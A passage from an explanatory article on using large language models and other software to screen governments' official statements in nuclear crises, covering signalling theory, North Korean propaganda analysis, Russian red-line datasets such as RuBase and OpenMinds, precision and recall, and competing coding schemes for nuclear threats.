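# Machine screening of official statements in crises and nuclear signalling

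## What official statements tell analysts in a crisis

In machine screening of official statements, software, now mainly a large language model, sorts the public texts and speeches of governments, their officials and their state media by how soon a person should read them. Screening is of most interest in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, when ministries, leaders and newspapers put out more text than analysts can read, and a few sentences may show that a government is ready to escalate. Analysts, rather than the software, determine whether a threat is real, as far as anyone can, and they draw on much besides the text. The work rests on an older theory of why governments' words are hard to believe and on the craft of interpreting them despite that difficulty.

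### Signals and cheap talk

A signal is a word or act by which a state tries to change what others believe it will do. LeMay, Lane and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for sending one in *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report on American presidential directives. A state wants its adversary to know which lines it will defend, so that the adversary does not blunder into a war without having considered the consequences. Allies and the public at home also notice these signals. Some signals never take the form of an official statement, so a screen that covers only official texts would miss them. For example, LeMay and colleagues repeat an account by the scholars Brendan Green and Austin Long that the Carter administration deliberately leaked Presidential Directive 59 to the *New York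 Times* so that Moscow would learn that the United States was targeting the Soviet political leadership.

Official statements are a poor guide to whether a government will fight, because governments gain by bluffing. A government that would back down has reason to sound as firm as one that would fight, because it will get a better settlement if the other side believes it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bring no direct loss to the sender. Such messages can still carry information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the formal treatment to a paper by Crawford and Sobel, who showed that the messages can be more precise when the sender's and listener's interests are closer. Adversaries in a crisis agree on little, so by this reasoning their statements should be imprecise. Analysts could perhaps distinguish a grave warning from routine abuse, but not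 determine the odds of war. Trager also cites Sartori's work on reputation. A government that expects to bargain again has a reason to keep its threats believable, which makes its current threats somewhat more credible.

Most later writers start from a distinction that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* recounts that he contrasted signals that a state can send with little sacrifice with what he called indices, behaviour that a state can't easily fake because it requires too much sacrifice or is too much a part of what the state is. A speech is ordinarily a signal that requires little sacrifice.

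Jervis was building on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked in the 1960s on the hardest case, a threat that would ruin the state that carried it out. A government's promise to start a nuclear war over a border post is hard to believe. Schelling's answer was the manipulation of risk. A passenger who threatens to capsize a rowing boat with himself in it sounds absurd, but if he starts to rock it, the others will pay attention, because it may capsize whether he wants it to or not. Similarly, a government that puts its nuclear forces on alert raises the chance of a war that neither side chose, without promising to do anything.

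James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways in which leaders can make a threat credible. They can tie their hands by making statements that would badly damage their standing at home if they later backed down. In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush said publicly that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait would not stand. If he had then let it stand, Congress and the voters could have held those words against him. Leaders can also sink costs by paying for something before anyone knows how the crisis will end. Fearon's example is mobilising troops. The United States did this in 1990 when it sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to the Gulf, at an expense it could not recover whether or not they fought.

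Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties a state's hands, because troops in place also raise the chance of winning and so make fighting more attractive. In his model, a state can bluff even when it mobilises. The historical evidence for audience costs is weaker than the theory suggests. Case studies found that leaders relied on them only occasionally, and that publics cared about national honour whether or not anyone had issued an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments facing democratic threats did not seem to reason about such costs in the way the theory expects. An analyst therefore cannot treat a threat as binding merely because a leader made it in public.

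Even so, the theory gives analysts a reason to read official statements. LeMay and colleagues summarize Fearon as finding that leaders rely on tying hands during a crisis and on sinking costs for long-term strategy. If that is right, much of what governments do to be believed in a crisis is done through public statements.

### Reading state media by hand

Governments have employed people to read hostile media for clues since at least the Second World War. Analysts at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, studied German radio and press and tried to infer the calculations behind Nazi propaganda. Alexander George's *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1955), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined their problem of predicting an opponent's initiatives from what he tells his public. George had the other side's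 records, which students of intelligence seldom get. According to the abstract of the 1956 journal version, he compared the analysts' wartime inferences with the historical data and tried to write down the methods that had worked.

Analysts had mixed results with German broadcasts in the Second World War. A review of George's 1959 book *Propaganda Analysis*, released from the CIA's files, describes how British analysts estimated when a new German weapon might arrive. Germany had promised to retaliate with it, and the analysts assumed that Goebbels would not risk promising revenge to his own public more than three months ahead. American analysts did less well on the same problem. They also gave no warning of German concern about North Africa before the Allied landings there, although they had the broadcasts, because nobody had briefed them to look for it and they were still searching for signs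 about a second front across the Channel.

*Understanding North Korea's Public Messaging* (Rachel Minyoung Lee, 2022) describes the modern practice of reading official statements. Lee read North Korean media for the CIA's open-source service from 2000 to 2019. Her main example is a campaign that began on 17 September 2021, when the Korean Central News Agency (KCNA), which writes largely for readers abroad, carried a commentary by Kim Myong Chol on American "double-dealing" over weapons tests. Within days Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, issued press statements on the same theme. Kim Jong Un repeated it on 29 September in a speech to the Supreme People's Assembly, the country's legislature, and the campaign ran until 23 October.

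North Korea had complained of double standards for years, but Lee writes that the Kims now, for the first time, made ending them a precondition for better relations with the South. A government that states its conditions may be preparing to negotiate, and Lee reads the campaign as the public side of a decision to return to diplomacy. In the same speech, Kim Jong Un announced that he would restore the telephone hotlines between the two Koreas, and they reopened on 4 October.

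Analysts interpret official statements using five elements whose initials spell LATTE: level, audience, timing, tone and everything else. Level is the authority of the speaker and of the form the statement takes. North Korea has a well-established ranking of forms, and its choice of form shows how far the regime is committing itself. In 2017 it answered the US National Security Strategy with a press statement by the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson. It answered the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review one level lower, through the spokesperson of a Foreign Ministry institute. By 2019, with talks under way, it answered the US Missile Defense Review only with an analysis in the party newspaper and some news reports that cited third parties. The regime was still criticizing US policy, but it used lower-level forms to avoid disrupting the diplomacy.

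Analysts also check whether the regime carried a message at home or only abroad. The first items of the 2021 campaign ran only in outlets for foreigners, which left room for retreat. Kim Jong Un's speech ran in both foreign and domestic outlets, and Lee takes this to mean that the policy was now fixed. The reasoning is close to Fearon's tying of hands, though it is much less clear who would punish the leader for a reversal in a state without elections.

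Analysts judge the timing of a statement by comparing it with the usual delay. North Korea normally takes one or two days to react to remarks by senior American officials or to a United Nations resolution. Unusual silence is also informative. North Korean state media broke with habit by saying nothing about the election of the South Korean president Lee Myung-bak in 2007 or his inauguration in 2008. Then, on 1 April 2008, the party newspaper attacked his policy point by point in one of its rare authoritative "commentator" articles.

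To judge tone, analysts mostly watch the set phrases that official media repeat, because a change is easy to notice for anyone who knows the old wording. In 2016 Kim Jong Un told Xi Jinping, on the anniversary of their countries' treaty, that he would "consolidate" relations. In 2021, after five summits, the matching telegram promised to "ceaselessly develop the friendly and cooperative relations". Harsh language can also hide a softer position. When North Korea blew up the inter-Korean liaison office in June 2020, its report was menacing but ended by making any next step depend on the South's behaviour. Kim suspended the operation a week later.

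Analysts need a baseline, a record of what the same speaker or outlet said on earlier occasions of the same kind. Without one, they read too much into a phrase. In April 2021 Kim Jong Un called on party officials to wage another "Arduous March", the regime's name for the famine years of the 1990s, and many Western outlets reported this as a warning of famine. The phrase had been a guideline for the whole country in the 1996 New Year editorial, but in 2021 it came in closing remarks to a conference of party cell secretaries, and no national campaign followed. A keyword search would not have distinguished the two uses.

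Lee described the 2021 campaign with hindsight. On 17 September, a reader had only a single commentary, a low-ranking type of statement, and it stood out only because KCNA rarely carries signed pieces. Sorting statements by the speaker's rank would have put it near the bottom. The hierarchy of statements is also changing. Since 2019, the main newspapers have almost stopped publishing commentaries on foreign policy, and press statements in the names of individual officials, once rare, have become the most common kind of official statement.

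### Finding, labelling and assessing

An analyst who reads a statement in this way has to find it among the rest, label it (speaker, audience, subject and any condition attached) and assess how much danger it points to. Analysts often do all three at one sitting.

In LeMay and colleagues' study, people did the first two tasks separately and did not have to judge whether war was likely. One analyst skimmed each presidential directive and marked it Yes, No or Maybe for whether it concerned nuclear matters. A second analyst read every Yes and Maybe and could challenge the first analyst's decision. The second analyst then picked one dominant category out of seven, such as threat of force or funding, and wrote a brief summary. A third reader repeated the review and marked every category that applied.

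Specialists have disagreed longest about assessment. *Propanal* (Terrazas 2021), a US Army thesis on the early history of the field, describes the field's best-known success. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered North Korea, analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, by then part of the CIA, estimated that there were 100,000 or more of them, based solely on how unusual Beijing's propaganda campaign was. Other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". But the CIA's own Office of Current Intelligence still doubted the method. It held that analysts should draw conclusions only about the nature and direction of the propaganda, and called anything further "dangerous" and "hazardous". The Korean estimate shows that this limit was too strict for skilled people with a long baseline. Some of the other successes Terrazas lists are weaker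 evidence, because analysts judged only in retrospect that they would have predicted them.

Screening software can search all incoming material and attach labels that depend on a statement's wording. To do this, it follows coding rules, which are the written definitions that people or models use to label a text, including the categories of nuclear statement. Labels that depend on a baseline are harder because the software also needs earlier statements. Lee separates the "what" of a message from the "so what", and analysts still have to work out the "so what" themselves.

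A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. To label a statement, a person gives the model the coding rules and the statement, and instructs it to answer with one of the permitted labels.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Three numbers describe how well a screen sorts statements. Suppose 100 statements arrive overnight, and experts would judge 10 of them relevant if they had time to read them all. The screen flags 20 for an analyst and discards the other 80, which nobody normally reads.

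| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Discard pile | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all statements that are relevant, here 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are relevant, here 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. Recall is the share of relevant statements that the screen flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.

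Raising recall usually lowers precision. If the screen flagged 40 statements, it might catch all 10 relevant ones, but precision would fall to 25 per cent and the analyst would have twice as much to read. The analyst finds the 12 false alarms the same morning, but the two missed statements are among the 80 that nobody has opened, so recall cannot be calculated from the flagged statements alone. In a real crisis the base rate may be far below 10 per cent, and precision then falls even if the screen is just as good at telling relevant statements from irrelevant ones.

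## The case for machine screening, and the case against

Supporters of machine screening point first to the volume of text. HCSS's *Russia Knowledge Database*, a project page of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies in the Netherlands, describes the amount of Russian-language material as "previously unmanageable". In an account reprinted by the Kyiv Post, the research company OpenMinds says it collected more than 1.2 million posts from ten popular Russian political channels on the messaging service Telegram, including those of state news agencies. The posts run from January 2021 to November 2024 and average about 840 a day. A reader who spent half a minute on each would need seven hours to read one day's posts.

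Software can get through a night's output before the analysts arrive. It also applies the same instructions to every statement, whereas a tired reader skims. A program given instructions as poor as those of the wartime American analysts who overlooked North Africa would have made the same mistake, but its users could correct the instructions and rerun the whole collection more cheaply than any team of readers could reread it. Because software is consistent, however, a model that misreads a stock phrase will probably misread it every time.

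Screening should also make it harder to pick only the quotations that fit. Western writers disagree about Moscow's "red lines", the acts it says it will not tolerate. Some think the warnings are bluffs and the West should go on arming Ukraine. Others think the warnings may express a real willingness to escalate, even to nuclear use, and advise restraint. A third camp sees brinkmanship as Schelling described it, which pushes the other side towards a compromise and leaves both a way out. Russian officials have said so much about red lines that each camp can find quotations to support its view. Scholars who have to account for every statement in a collection can't quote selectively so easily, though they still choose the collection and the categories.

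### The RuBase project

Adam Stulberg of Georgia Tech and Stephan De Spiegeleire of HCSS built RuBase partly to find out which of these camps is right. *Applying AI to Decipher Putin's Red Lines*, Georgia Tech's report of a talk the two gave at Tufts University in March 2026, describes the method. Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, gave the university two years of support from December 2024 for a sister project, StratBase. The foundation's list of its grants to the university, *Georgia Tech Research Corporation*, cites the West's "own analytical biases" as one reason for the support.

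The team used software to copy about 250,000 documents from 36 official Russian sources, including the Kremlin's website, government agencies and official Telegram channels. A language model scanned the documents segment by segment and flagged passages that might contain a red line or nuclear threat statement. The system then classified those passages along some 30 dimensions, such as the speaker, target, theme and intensity of the warning. Human researchers checked the labels along the way. The result was a searchable set of 1,924 red line statements and 357 nuclear threat statements. The team also runs a public site, RuBase's *Red Lines Dashboard*, which adds new data automatically every day.

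At three minutes a document, one person would need 12,500 hours, or about seven working years, to read the whole collection. Reading only the 2,281 statements in the final set would take 114 hours, or about three weeks. The checkers presumably read more than that, because they also saw passages that the model had flagged wrongly, but Georgia Tech does not say how many.

The seven-year figure is for reading a whole backlog, but an analyst in a crisis has to keep up with new documents as they arrive. Georgia Tech does not give the dates that the collection covers. If it covered only the 210 weeks that the team later analysed, the average would be about 1,200 documents a week, or 60 hours of reading, which two people could manage. If it covered a longer period, the weekly average would be lower. So for one country's official sources in ordinary weeks, volume is a weaker argument for machine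 screening than the total suggests. It is a stronger argument when output surges, when analysts must follow several governments at once, or when they must also read state media and social media.

The two totals, 250,000 documents and 2,281 red line statements, are also in different units. A document may be a two-line post or a long speech, and one speech may contain several red line statements, so dividing one total by the other does not give a base rate. It suggests only that relevant documents are scarce, at most about one in a hundred, unless the team removed many repeats. HCSS's *RUW Database Overview*, a status page for its database on the war, has separate columns for documents, chunks of text and relevant chunks. Other RuBase figures are harder to reconcile. RuBase's *AI-Augmented Defense Research* (2026), the programme of a workshop held less than three weeks after the Tufts talk,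 gives the number of official statements processed as "50,000+", not 250,000. Both figures may be right if the team was counting a subset or a different unit, but an outsider can't tell.

Georgia Tech calls the human checks rigorous but gives no error rates, and a search in October 2026 found no technical report that gives them. Outsiders therefore don't know how many red line statements the first filter missed, or how many of the 1,924 statements another expert would reject. The missed statements matter more, because they go unnoticed unless someone checks a sample of what the filter discarded.

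HCSS was more candid about an earlier RuBase study. In *A Militarily Regenerated Russia as a Future Threat to NATO*, De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko (2025) used several language models on more than 197,000 Russian-language documents to see how Russians discuss rebuilding their army and what they say about NATO. They called the work a proof of concept and wrote that their validation, which used language models as judges and a limited human review of small samples, was not enough for definitive policy conclusions. According to a note in the report, the team had since made substantial progress on a fuller evaluation. Georgia Tech does not say whether the red line work went through that evaluation.

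Some related projects publish such checks. For *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026), two military officers with expertise in North Korea independently labelled a sample of online posts, then agreed on a final label for each. The model's labels differed from theirs in 11.6 per cent of the posts from the Iran part of the sample and 18.0 per cent of those from the North Korea part. One recurring difference was that the model marked reports of summits and negotiations as neutral when the officers had marked them as diplomacy. *Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (2026) tests 89 machine-learned topics against the themes the Kremlin attaches to its texts. Neither project dealt with red lines, so their results are little evidence of RuBase's accuracy, but they show that publishing such a check is practical.

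### What 99.9 per cent confidence can establish

Stulberg and De Spiegeleire used the finished set to study timing and found that Russian red line statements mostly come after Western actions rather than before them. They reported 99.9 per cent statistical confidence in this result. For this analysis, they joined the statements to about 30 other datasets on the war, covering battles, sanctions, military aid, refugee flows and other subjects, with more than 52 million rows in all. They turned these into a network of 1.1 million linked facts and ran a graph neural network, a model that learns patterns in such networks, over 210 weekly snapshots.

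A confidence level of 99.9 per cent usually means that if red line statements and Western actions were unrelated, a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. It does not measure the probability that the finding is true or show whether the labels are right. If the filter were better at recognizing warnings that name a Western act than vague ones, the set would contain too many reactions, but the confidence figure would be just as high.

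Georgia Tech does not say which test produced the figure, which could matter a good deal. Neighbouring weeks of a war resemble each other, so 210 of them hold less evidence than 210 independent trials, and a test that ignores this will give too much confidence. The network had 5.1 million adjustable parameters, which makes it easy to fit patterns that will not recur. When a speech and an aid package fall in the same week, a weekly snapshot alone can't show whether the speech was a response to the package or a warning against it. Western governments also debate large weapons deliveries in public for weeks, and a Russian statement made during the debate comes after the proposal but before the decision.

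Even if the timing is right, it would not show that the warnings fail. When a warning works, the Western government drops its plan, and the data then contain a warning with no Western action after it. Successful warnings would therefore look much like statements that preceded nothing. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which plans Western governments had considered and abandoned, and public records of events seldom include that.

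The same difficulty affects the "self-defeating rhetoric cycle" that Stulberg and De Spiegeleire describe, in which the West sends aid, Russian leaders issue red line warnings, Western media amplify them, and Western governments respond by increasing their support. Each mid-cycle warning follows one Western action and precedes the next, so whether it counts as a reaction depends on how long a gap the researchers allow between action and warning.

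The two scholars also think Western analysts go wrong by "mirror imaging", or assuming that Russian leaders use threats as Western leaders would. They suggest that red line talk is better understood as reflexive control, a Soviet-era approach in which one side shapes what its opponent perceives so that the opponent voluntarily chooses what suits the first side. On this view, Russian vagueness is deliberate. That may be so, but timing alone can't show it, because a statement that follows a Western action could equally be a bluff, an expression of anger or a message to the public at home.

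For screening, the finding is more useful as a baseline. If a red line statement normally follows a Western announcement, analysts can give more attention to one that follows no particular event. Stulberg and De Spiegeleire also found that nuclear threat statements more closely track Ukraine's own operations, especially its strikes inside Russia, and they think these statements carry more weight. Red line statements outnumber nuclear threats by more than five to one, so the threats would be hard to find in a single queue. But even if most red line statements are routine, an individual one may not be. If 99 in every 100 were routine, about 19 of the 1,924 would not be, and those are the ones an analyst wants to find.

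### When the danger is not in the words

The main objection to screening is that a government's words may be a poor guide to the danger it poses. A government can threaten constantly and do nothing, or prepare to act and keep quiet. North Korea's English-language propaganda is a good test of the first possibility because there is so much of it. From 1997 to 2006, the state news agency KCNA directed 1,222 pieces of extreme language at the United States, South Korea and Japan: 790 insults, 302 threats and 130 claims that one of the three was about to attack.

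A single scholar coded these articles, counting each expression at most once per article. He then used regression, which estimates how much one quantity rises or falls with another, to compare the totals with negotiations, American military activity, and North Korea's own provocations, such as missile tests, nuclear tests and attacks on the South.

| Events compared with KCNA's hostile language | Direction | Share of variation explained | Statistically significant? |
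|---|---|---|---|
| Six-Party Talks on the North's nuclear programme | Less hostile | 49% | Yes |
| South Korea's conciliatory Sunshine Policy | Less hostile | 9% | Yes |
| US military operations overseas | More hostile | 13% | Yes |
| US-led exercises in the region | More hostile | 7% | Yes |
| North Korean provocations | Slightly more hostile | 3% | No |

Threats alone and claims of imminent attack also showed no significant relation to provocations. A burst of abuse from KCNA would have given an analyst very little reason to expect a missile launch. The link seems closer to the public because foreigners mostly pay attention to North Korea during provocations, and then they notice language that was there all along.

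The study does not settle whether North Korean statements can warn of trouble. The period contains only one nuclear test, in October 2006, and with so few large events, a real but modest relation could easily go undetected. The articles were in English, for readers abroad, and Lee's work suggests that a message carried only abroad commits the regime less than one that also runs at home. The count also gives an insult in a minor commentary the same weight as one in a government statement. Sorting the statements by rank might have revealed more. The result does rule out, at least for those years, the crude method of expecting trouble in proportion to how loud the agency was.

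KCNA's language responded to US actions, a result similar to RuBase's. Both governments appear to issue much of their hostile language in response to events, though the studies used quite different methods.

The second possibility, danger without threatening words, is harder to study because there is less text to count. An analysis by ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research centre, includes a well-known example. On 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty". The order contained no explicit threat or red line, and it did not match established Russian nuclear doctrine. Foreigners could not tell what had changed in practice. A screen that looked only for red lines and explicit nuclear threats might have missed it. Adding alert orders to the coding rules would fix this, but no rule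 will help if a government moves its weapons and publishes nothing.

Counting explicit threats can also give a false picture of how dangerous a month was. OpenMinds built its Russian Threats Index from the 1.2 million Telegram posts. It kept the 106,000 that cited Russian officials, then searched these for words such as "response", "strike" and "red line", which left 940. A language model then removed irrelevant posts and recorded who was threatening whom, why, and with what. The company's staff checked the results by hand. The keyword search had discarded more than 99 per cent of the posts citing officials before the model processed any, so the index would have missed any threat that used none of the keywords.

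OpenMinds set the index at 100 for January 2022, the month before the invasion. It reached a high of 120 in September 2024, about 40 per cent above the October 2022 peak of 85. The company attributes the rise mainly to Western decisions about letting Ukraine fire long-range missiles into Russia. The comparison with October 2022 makes the rise look larger than it was, since the index was only 20 per cent above its pre-invasion level. The September 2024 figure is also based on just 11 unique threats, so a few different decisions by the model or the checkers might have changed the ranking of the months.

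Perkovich (2026) writes that nuclear risk was more salient in September and October 2022 than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis. Yet the index in October was 15 per cent below its pre-invasion level, and in November it was at its second-lowest point in the series. An analyst who watched only the total would have worried more in January 2022 and September 2024 than in October 2022. The mix of threats was more informative, because nuclear threats made up 30 per cent of the October total.

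The index also contains some evidence for the other side. In January and February 2022 Russian officials mostly made abstract statements about red lines and "serious" decisions, the kind that analysts are most tempted to dismiss, and an invasion followed. Threats later became more concrete, with the abstract share falling from 48 per cent in 2022 to 27 per cent in 2023 and the military and nuclear share rising from 30 per cent in 2022 to 54 per cent in 2024. Russia had still not used a nuclear weapon by the end of that period. Neither the number of threats nor their precision was therefore a dependable guide to what Russia would do.

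### Putting statements in order without forecasting

The usual reply is that a screen only determines what a person reads first and does not forecast anything. The person then weighs the statement against troop movements, satellite pictures, private messages and the speaker's past behaviour. An analyst would want to see the order of 27 February within minutes, whether it was a bluff or not. Official statements are also useful for more than predicting attacks. For example, anyone about to negotiate would want to know that KCNA's language softened during negotiations.

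I think of this as a sound reply with a condition attached.

Using a model to decide which official statements to read first helps only if some statements, some of the time, matter more than the rest in ways that a reader can recognize. The successes of hand analysis, such as the 1950 estimate of Chinese troops in Korea, suggest that some do, but they do not show that a model can identify those statements.

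Some projects try to forecast what governments will do. Ji and Zhong (2024), in *Predicting North Korea's Policy Changes Through Propaganda*, built a Policy Change Index from *Rodong Sinmun*, the ruling party's newspaper. They modelled it on an earlier index that Zhong helped create for China's *People's Daily*. They reason that the regime has to prepare its public for a new policy, so the newspaper will give a subject more prominence before the government acts.

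Ji and Zhong train a model on four years of articles to predict which ones ran on the front page, then apply it to the next three months. If its performance changes markedly, the editors' priorities have probably shifted. The size of the change is the value of their index. A language model sorts the articles by subject to help explain the shift. When the first model predicts that articles on a subject will run inside the paper but the editors put them on the front page, that subject is probably becoming a higher priority.

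On 1 April 2023 the index was 0.1, and the rising subject was defence. In February and March, the front page had carried ten articles that the model had predicted would not appear there, mostly about long-range missiles and military readiness. On 13 April North Korea launched the Hwasong-18, its first solid-fuelled intercontinental missile. But the index had been higher on 1 March, at 0.14, when the main rising subject was social policy and ideology. Ji and Zhong know of no major event in that area around then, apart from Kim Jong Un's long absence from public view in January.

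The April success is also less impressive because major events were so frequent. Ji and Zhong list 12 between March 2022 and March 2024, and at least one followed within three months of 19 of the 23 monthly readings, whatever the index showed. A forecaster who predicted a major event every month would have been right more than four times in five. The index is easier to defend as a reading aid. It directs an analyst to ten articles that the editors treated unusually, and it finds them by their place in the newspaper, which a filter on wording would ignore.

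RuBase's builders also sometimes go beyond ordering. Their workshop programme lists "Predict" as the last step of the red line work and offers early warning and detection of escalation thresholds. But the results in Georgia Tech's account are patterns in past data. To support a claim of early warning, the team would have to record its forecasts before the events and publish the failures along with the successes.

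RuBase's documents from 2025 and 2026 also disclose some government involvement. De Spiegeleire and Pavlenko did their study under a framework agreement between HCSS and the Royal Netherlands Army, though the report carries a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement by the army. The team held its March 2026 workshop at IRSEM, the French defence ministry's institute for strategic research, and HCSS invites governments to use RuBase in their planning. These documents show governments supporting and hosting research, but not a ministry or intelligence service letting a language model decide which foreign statements its analysts read first. A service that did so would have good reason to say little about it, because an adversary who knew the filter's rules could word statements to trigger or evade it.

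## Deciding what counts as a signal

Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, counted 135 nuclear threats by top Russian officials between 24 February 2022, when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and 17 December 2024 (*Putin claims Russia is not engaged in nuclear saber-rattling*, 2024). Perkovich's *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) examined the same war and found only one threat that was more than an allusion. Most of the gap comes from what each counted as a threat. Whoever writes a screen's coding rules will therefore largely decide how many threats it finds.

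### Why the counts differ

VOA's fact-checkers did not define a threat when they reported their count of 135, but their examples suggest a loose definition. They included a vague warning of "nuclear apocalypses" from the former president Dmitry Medvedev, as well as vows to turn foreign cities "into radioactive ash". They attributed 27 of the threats to Putin, and several of those were attempts to justify moving nuclear weapons to Belarus.

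VOA counted five nuclear threats by Putin in 2022, nine in 2023 and 13 in 2024. Perkovich places the one serious threat in September and early October 2022, the year with the lowest count. If he is right, the yearly totals mislead in the same way as the OpenMinds index.

Writers on the Cold War had the same disagreement. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The scholar Richard Betts found American threats in at least five cases, including ones in 1973 and 1980, within Bundy's period. Betts counted as a threat any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used if a dispute did not end acceptably.

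Two larger totals cover more than threats, so they are not comparable with VOA's count of 135. *The Long Shadow*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on nearly 450 items, which include policy announcements as well as public statements. A German and Czech chronology has more than 400 entries, which cover actions as well as words, and Western signals as well as Russian ones.

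After the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 ended in a ceasefire, President Trump claimed to have stopped a nuclear conflict and said "it could have been a bad nuclear war". Perkovich reports that two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, one by Pakistani analysts and one by an Indian analyst, concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one. Both claims could be true, since a war can turn nuclear without anyone threatening it first. But a screen that searched for talk of nuclear war would have flagged Trump's statement, even though he was not a party to the fighting, and a count of such flags would have made the crisis look like an exchange of threats.

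### Eight categories for Russian signals

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) compiled the chronology with the Peace Research Center Prague. Horovitz and Smetana's *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics* sets out the chronology's coding rules, which have eight categories each for Russia and the West. The Russian categories also cover statements by Belarusian officials.

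| Code | Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Affirmatory deterrence | Restating existing doctrine or red lines, with nothing new |
| R2 | Active coercion | Setting a condition for nuclear use that is more specific than doctrine or goes beyond it |
| R3 | Tacit signalling | Actions such as nuclear exercises, missile tests and unusual movements of launchers |
| R4 | Anticipatory policy | Hinting at a future change, such as a new doctrine or a return to nuclear testing |
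| R5 | Policy adjustment | Formally making such a change |
| R6 | Escalation risk | Warning that events may run out of control, without stating an intention to use nuclear weapons |
| R7 | Blame deflection | Presenting Russia's nuclear steps as a responsible answer to Western behaviour |
| R8 | De-escalation | Lowering the temperature, for instance by offering arms control talks |

These categories separate statements that a single "nuclear threat" label would combine. A minister's statement belongs in R1 if it quotes the doctrine and in R2 if it adds a new condition, though both may use the same grave tone. R3 and R5 also include official announcements without threatening language, such as a defence ministry's notice that it has tested a missile. RuBase's two labels, red line statement and nuclear threat statement, are much coarser.

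In the documentation, Horovitz and Smetana describe an escalation scale from 1 to 8 on which a higher number means more escalatory rhetoric, but category 8 is de-escalation. If the scale reuses the category numbers, an official who promises to keep the war non-nuclear gets the highest escalation score, and one who sets a new condition for nuclear use gets a 2. Averaging the numbers would also mislead, because an R2 and an R8 average to 5, the number for a formal change of policy, which neither speaker made.

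The dataset may hold a separate intensity rating that the documentation describes badly. A user can check by looking at the scale values of entries labelled R8. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the codes as category names, which means counting the R2 entries in a month but not averaging or plotting the code numbers.

Users should also check which statements the researchers left out of the dataset. *Russia's Nuclear Signaling in the War Against Ukraine* (Horovitz and Smetana, 2026) describes the dataset as a collection of all "politically significant" statements and actions with a nuclear dimension from February 2022 to November 2025. The dataset's documentation gives the period as autumn 2021 to January 2025 and does not describe the collection as exhaustive. For the months before the invasion, the researchers deliberately excluded several contentious subjects, including Russia's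 demands about Ukrainian membership of NATO. A team could use the dataset as the start of a reference set but would have to add examples of statements that the researchers judged irrelevant.

### Perkovich's terms and questions

Perkovich uses fewer terms. He calls any attempt to influence people's fear of nuclear war a manipulation, and he divides manipulations meant to frighten into words and actions. Words can be allusions or expressed threats. An allusion refers to a state's nuclear weapons and the damage they could do, without conveying "a specific or imminent threat" to use them. One of his examples is Trump's boast in January 2018 that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's.

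Actions can be gestures, which a state wants others to notice, or preparations for actual use, which it would probably try to hide. Perkovich classifies Putin's alert order of 27 February 2022 as an allusion accompanied by a gesture. He calls words or deeds that calm people down "relieving manipulations", a category that roughly matches SWP's R8.

In this vocabulary, an expressed threat is an official statement backed by gestures or preparations, which together convey that nuclear weapons may be used soon unless an adversary does or stops doing something. The same sentence can therefore be an allusion one week and part of a threat the next, depending on what the missile crews are doing. A model given only the sentence cannot apply this definition.

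Perkovich suggests four questions for judging how grave a statement is:

1. Did the leader with authority to launch nuclear weapons make the statement, or associate himself with it?
2. Does it make a clear demand of an adversary?
3. Do the state's losses meet the criteria for nuclear use that its doctrine or leaders have set?
4. Is immediate action necessary to relieve the threat to the state or its leader, or to prevent an adversary from using nuclear weapons first?

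The firmer the yes to each question, the graver the statement. Perkovich doubts that many answers will be a plain yes or no, so he proposes colours, from white for an unquestioned no, through yellow, to dark red for the most dangerous. Grey means the assessor lacks the information to answer.

### Three statements by Putin, coded twice

Three of Putin's statements from 2022 show where the schemes can be applied from the text alone. He made the first at a news conference with French President Macron, about two weeks before the invasion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Putin reminds everyone that Ukraine joining NATO could lead to nuclear war* (2022) quotes him as saying that if Ukraine joined NATO and tried to retake Crimea by force, European countries would automatically be drawn into a war with Russia. He conceded that NATO was stronger overall but added that Russia was one of the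 world's leading nuclear powers. A longer extract from the Russian state agency Sputnik (2022) includes the sentence "There will be no winners" and a warning that Europeans would be drawn in against their will.

In SWP's terms this looks most like R6, a warning of events out of control. A coder could argue for R2 because the sentence is conditional, but the stated consequence is war, and Putin did not say that Russia would use nuclear weapons in it. The length of the extract also matters, because without the sentence about winners the passage reads more like a plain reminder of Russia's strength. The date is uncertain too, since Rettman (2022), in *‘Do you want France to fight with Russia?’ Putin asks*, puts the remarks on Monday 7 February and Perkovich puts them on 8 February. A date field therefore needs a rule, such as always using the date of the official transcript.

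On 21 September 2022, with his army in retreat, Putin announced a partial mobilization. According to the translation in JURIST's *Putin escalates Ukraine rhetoric with mobilization executive order, nuclear threats, annexation hints* (2022), he said that if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us". He added that he was not bluffing. The promise does not contain the word "nuclear", which appears a little later, when he accuses others of nuclear blackmail.

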